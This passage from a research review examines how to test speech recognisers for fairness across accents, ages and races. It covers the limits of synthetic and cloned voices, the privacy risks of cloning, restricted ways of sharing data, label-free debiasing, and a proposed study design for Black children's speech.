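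Halychanskyi and colleagues ran a similar check by replacing speech sounds at random, as often as the language model had changed them. Training on the random changes helped the recogniser almost as much as training on the imitated accent. The recogniser had mostly learned to tolerate odd pronunciation, so a lower error rate after training does not show that the synthetic speech resembled Korean English.

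Adding synthetic recordings is still worthwhile for a team with very few real ones. With three real Indian-accented recordings, adding 500 synthetic ones cut the error rate from 19.5% to 16.8%. But from about eight real recordings onwards (about 25 for Korean English), the real ones alone did better than the mixture. On the air traffic recordings, the best mixture of real and synthetic speech had an error rate of 21.6%, slightly better than real speech alone, but adding recordings that software had converted to a native accent made the result worse (25.9%).

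### Can a test on synthetic voices show unfairness?

Synthetic test sets make children's speech look much easier to recognize than it is. *Back to Basics* (2026), a test of speech recognition under difficult conditions, reports that Whisper's large model had a word error rate of 3.7% on synthetic children's speech and 21.7% on real children saying the same words. The lowest error rate among seven systems on real English-speaking children was 18.2%. In Goodarzi and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on clones got 2.1% of words wrong on cloned voices and 16.4% on real ones. They had removed every *um* and *uh* from the scripts, and their clones also differ from real children in rhythm and articulation.

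Synthetic accented speech can overstate a speech recognizer's errors on real accents. Whisper's small model got 14.1% of words wrong on real Korean-accented speech but 33.8% on Halychanskyi and colleagues' imitation of it, which was often hard to understand.

Synthetic speech that is too easy to recognize probably lowers error rates by different amounts for different groups, which would distort a fairness test. Equal reductions would cancel out and leave the gap between groups unchanged. But if the generator lowered the error rate by 18 percentage points for Black children and by 10 for white children, a true gap of 16 points would appear as 8.

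*Synthetic Twins* (Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how many randomly chosen real recordings would estimate the true error rate as well as a synthetic test set, using artificial copies of 507 Turkish recordings. The copies made with a ready-made voice were as informative as about 9 real recordings. The best copies, which used a clone of each speaker's voice and added the background noise and sound quality of the original, were as informative as 122 real recordings when tested on six recognisers and 70 when tested on nineteen. The uncertainty is large (49 to 239 for the higher figure), and the study did not compare groups of speakers.

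To make the clones, the team needed the original recording and a second recording of the same person. The method therefore cannot replace collecting speech, but it might let someone who holds a private test set publish clones in its place. However, a good clone also identifies the speaker. Speaker-recognition software gave two real recordings of one person an average similarity score of 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the clones in the best set and 0.12 for ready-made voices. Publishing clones of children's voices would expose the children to nearly the same attacks as publishing the originals.

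The best evidence for synthetic tests comes from Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*. They had Google's speech generator read 120 sentences in ten emotional styles and 24 adult voices, which varied by gender, age and accent. Because every voice says the same words in the same way, neither vocabulary nor recording quality can explain a difference between voices. One of OpenAI's voice models answered 93.8% of questions correctly when the voice was American and 88.1% when it had a Mandarin accent.

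They then compared the gaps with those on 60 hours of real conversation. Across 40 combinations of model and group, the two rankings of the gaps agreed closely (a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), so synthetic voices can probably show which models and accents to examine more closely. But the correlation reflects only the order of the gaps, not their size, and the voices included no children and no African American English. Their quality check also favoured clear speech, because they regenerated any clip in which transcription software got more than 5% of the words wrong. *Position* (2025), on how to evaluate synthetic speech responsibly, warns that such checks inherit the software's bias against some ways of speaking.

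Gaps in the source recordings also carry over into generated speech. *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025) trained its speech generators on recordings of men reading the Bible, so all the synthetic voices were male. *Finding A Voice* (2025) gave a chatbot an African American voice by copying the voice of someone whose interview with a linguist is in the public CORAAL collection. A generator for Black children's voices would need recordings of Black children too.

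A European company that has to rule out synthetic data before relying on Article 4a of the AI Act can cite these results, at least for children.

### Sharing under restrictions

The holder can limit what other people receive instead of changing the data. Several methods do this, and they differ in how much an outsider can check.

| Arrangement | What outsiders receive | Compatible with Article 4a's ban on access by others? | Who can repeat the test |
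|---|---|---|---|
| User agreement | A copy of the audio and labels | No | Approved teams |
| Secure computing environment | A login, but no copy | No | Approved teams, on the holder's machines |
| Model sent to the data | Error rates | Probably, if the company itself runs the test | Anyone with a model to submit |
| Third party holds the labels | Error rates for each group | Doubtful, since the third party is another party | Anyone whom the third party agrees to serve |

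All four are possible if the speakers, or their parents, have explicitly consented to them. The last column matters more for such datasets.

User agreements, which archives such as TalkBank already use, are cheap, but once a recipient has the files, only the contract prevents misuse.

In a secure environment, approved researchers log in to the data holder's computers, analyse the data there and take away only results that staff have checked. France's secure data access centre, CASD, handles confidential official statistics this way. Researchers cannot download the recordings, but they could still recognise a child's voice or record the playback on a phone. The environment also needs enough computing power to run large speech models.

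Sending the model to the data avoids both problems, because no outsider hears the recordings. The holder runs the software on a machine without an internet connection and returns average error rates. The holder should not return transcripts, since children mention names and places, and a dishonest developer could build a model that hides pieces of audio in its output. The main obstacle is that companies selling speech recognition as a cloud service seldom hand over the model, so testing services like the five in Koenecke and colleagues' study usually means sending them the children's voices.

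Berendsen and Beauxis-Aussalet, in *Fairness versus Privacy*, recommend a neutral organisation, such as a statistics office, that holds the sensitive data and runs the analysis itself. For speech, it could hold only the labels:

1. Each speaker receives a code and tells the third party, but not the testers, their ethnicity.
2. The testers run speech recognition on the audio and count the errors for each code.
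3. The third party combines the counts with the labels and returns one error rate per group.

The testers hear the recordings without seeing the labels, which a third party holds without access to the recordings. Testers may still be able to infer a label from a strong accent, and the averages can also reveal a child's result. If 35 children have an average WER of 0.300, and the average is 0.295 after one child's family withdraws, anyone can work out that the missing child's rate was 35 × 0.300 − 34 × 0.295 = 0.47. The third party should therefore not report on small groups and should rarely update its figures.

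Every restriction makes errors harder to find. Readers of the Sonos paper can dispute its p-value because the team published enough detail, and anyone with access to the audio can check the transcripts. Huynh and colleagues used a partial remedy in their video study of small children. They released annotations only for the clips from public archives and kept those from the parent-coaching programme private, but they reported the models' scores on the public clips separately, so outsiders can repeat that part of the evaluation.

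### Methods that need no labels

Developers can also try to reduce gaps without knowing who the speakers are. López and colleagues trained Telefónica's wake-phrase detector without demographic labels, using recordings in which they had blanked out random frequency bands. The software then could not rely too heavily on any one band, including those that vary with sex, age or accent.

They did use labels to check whether it had worked. Another technique, which makes some frequencies louder and others quieter, reduced the gap between men and women by 88% but widened the gap between accents by 40%. They report that blanking out bands reduced the accent gap by 40%, but the scores they list for each accent imply a reduction of only 3%. Without labels, nobody could have noticed either problem.

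A team without labels can still calculate an error rate for each speaker and find the speakers with the highest. This can prove that the software serves some people badly, but not that they belong to a particular group. Suppose 20 of 100 speakers are Black, nobody knows which, and the software has a WER of 0.40 for 20 speakers and 0.15 for the other 80. The data would fit anything from a WER 25 points higher for Black speakers than for the rest, if they are the 20 badly served speakers, to one about 6 points lower, if none of them is.

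*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) proves that proxies generally leave a range of possible answers rather than one. The range can be informative if even its lower end shows a gap. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) adds that when demographic labels are missing for some people, an audit cannot establish who benefited from a repair or whether the targeted gap changed.

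### A study of Black children's speech

Suppose an American university wants to know whether speech recognition makes more errors for Black children than for white children of the same age. It could combine these methods as follows.

1. University staff record the children with their own equipment, which keeps the study outside COPPA. They choose schools in one metropolitan area that both groups attend, and use the same room and microphone for everyone. Herron and colleagues warn that tests can otherwise pick up bias from the dataset itself.

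2. Parents state the child's race and age in years. The team rejects proxies because the question is about race. It also counts features of African American English in the transcripts, so that it can see how much of any gap goes with dialect.

3. The team compares two age bands, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10. It expects children to vary more than adults and assumes a spread of 0.20. To detect a gap of 10 points it needs 2 × 7.84 × 0.04 / 0.01, or about 63 children per group. That makes 252 children in four groups, and the team recruits 280 in case one in ten drops out.

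4. Each child repeats sentences after an adult and then tells a story from pictures. Nobody has to read. With identical sentences, vocabulary cannot explain a gap, a benefit that *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) points out, while the story brings out the child's own grammar. Transcribers who know the dialect write down what the child said, including *she happy* where the script had *she is happy*.

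5. A parent gives permission and the child agrees. The form allows tests by one named custodian, and a separate box covers commercial cloud services. A paid panel, drawn by lot from Black parents in the area, can veto any later use. When a child turns 18, the custodian asks for new consent and deletes the recordings if it gets none.

6. The custodian is a second institution that the panel has approved. It keeps the audio and the labels in separate files, and the university deletes its own copies after transcription. The team chooses this over user agreements because it could not recall copies.

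7. Developers send their models to the custodian. It tests a cloud service only if the company signs a contract to delete the audio and not to train on it, and only with children whose parents ticked the second box. If 70% did, each group would have 44 children, enough to detect a gap of about 12 points.

8. The team makes no clones of the children. It publishes the test sentences in a ready-made synthetic voice so that developers can check that their software runs, and reports no error rates from them.

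9. Before any test, the team publishes its plan for the analysis. It calculates one error rate per child and averages these for each group. To estimate the uncertainty, it redraws the sample of children at random thousands of times and recalculates the gap. Drawing whole children, instead of single recordings, avoids the mistake in the Sonos analysis. It publishes the spread between children as well, and the custodian releases no figure for fewer than 30 children and updates the results once a year.

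10. A second research team visits the custodian, transcribes a random tenth of the recordings again and repeats the calculations. The university has to budget for this from the start, along with the custodian's running costs until the youngest child turns 18.
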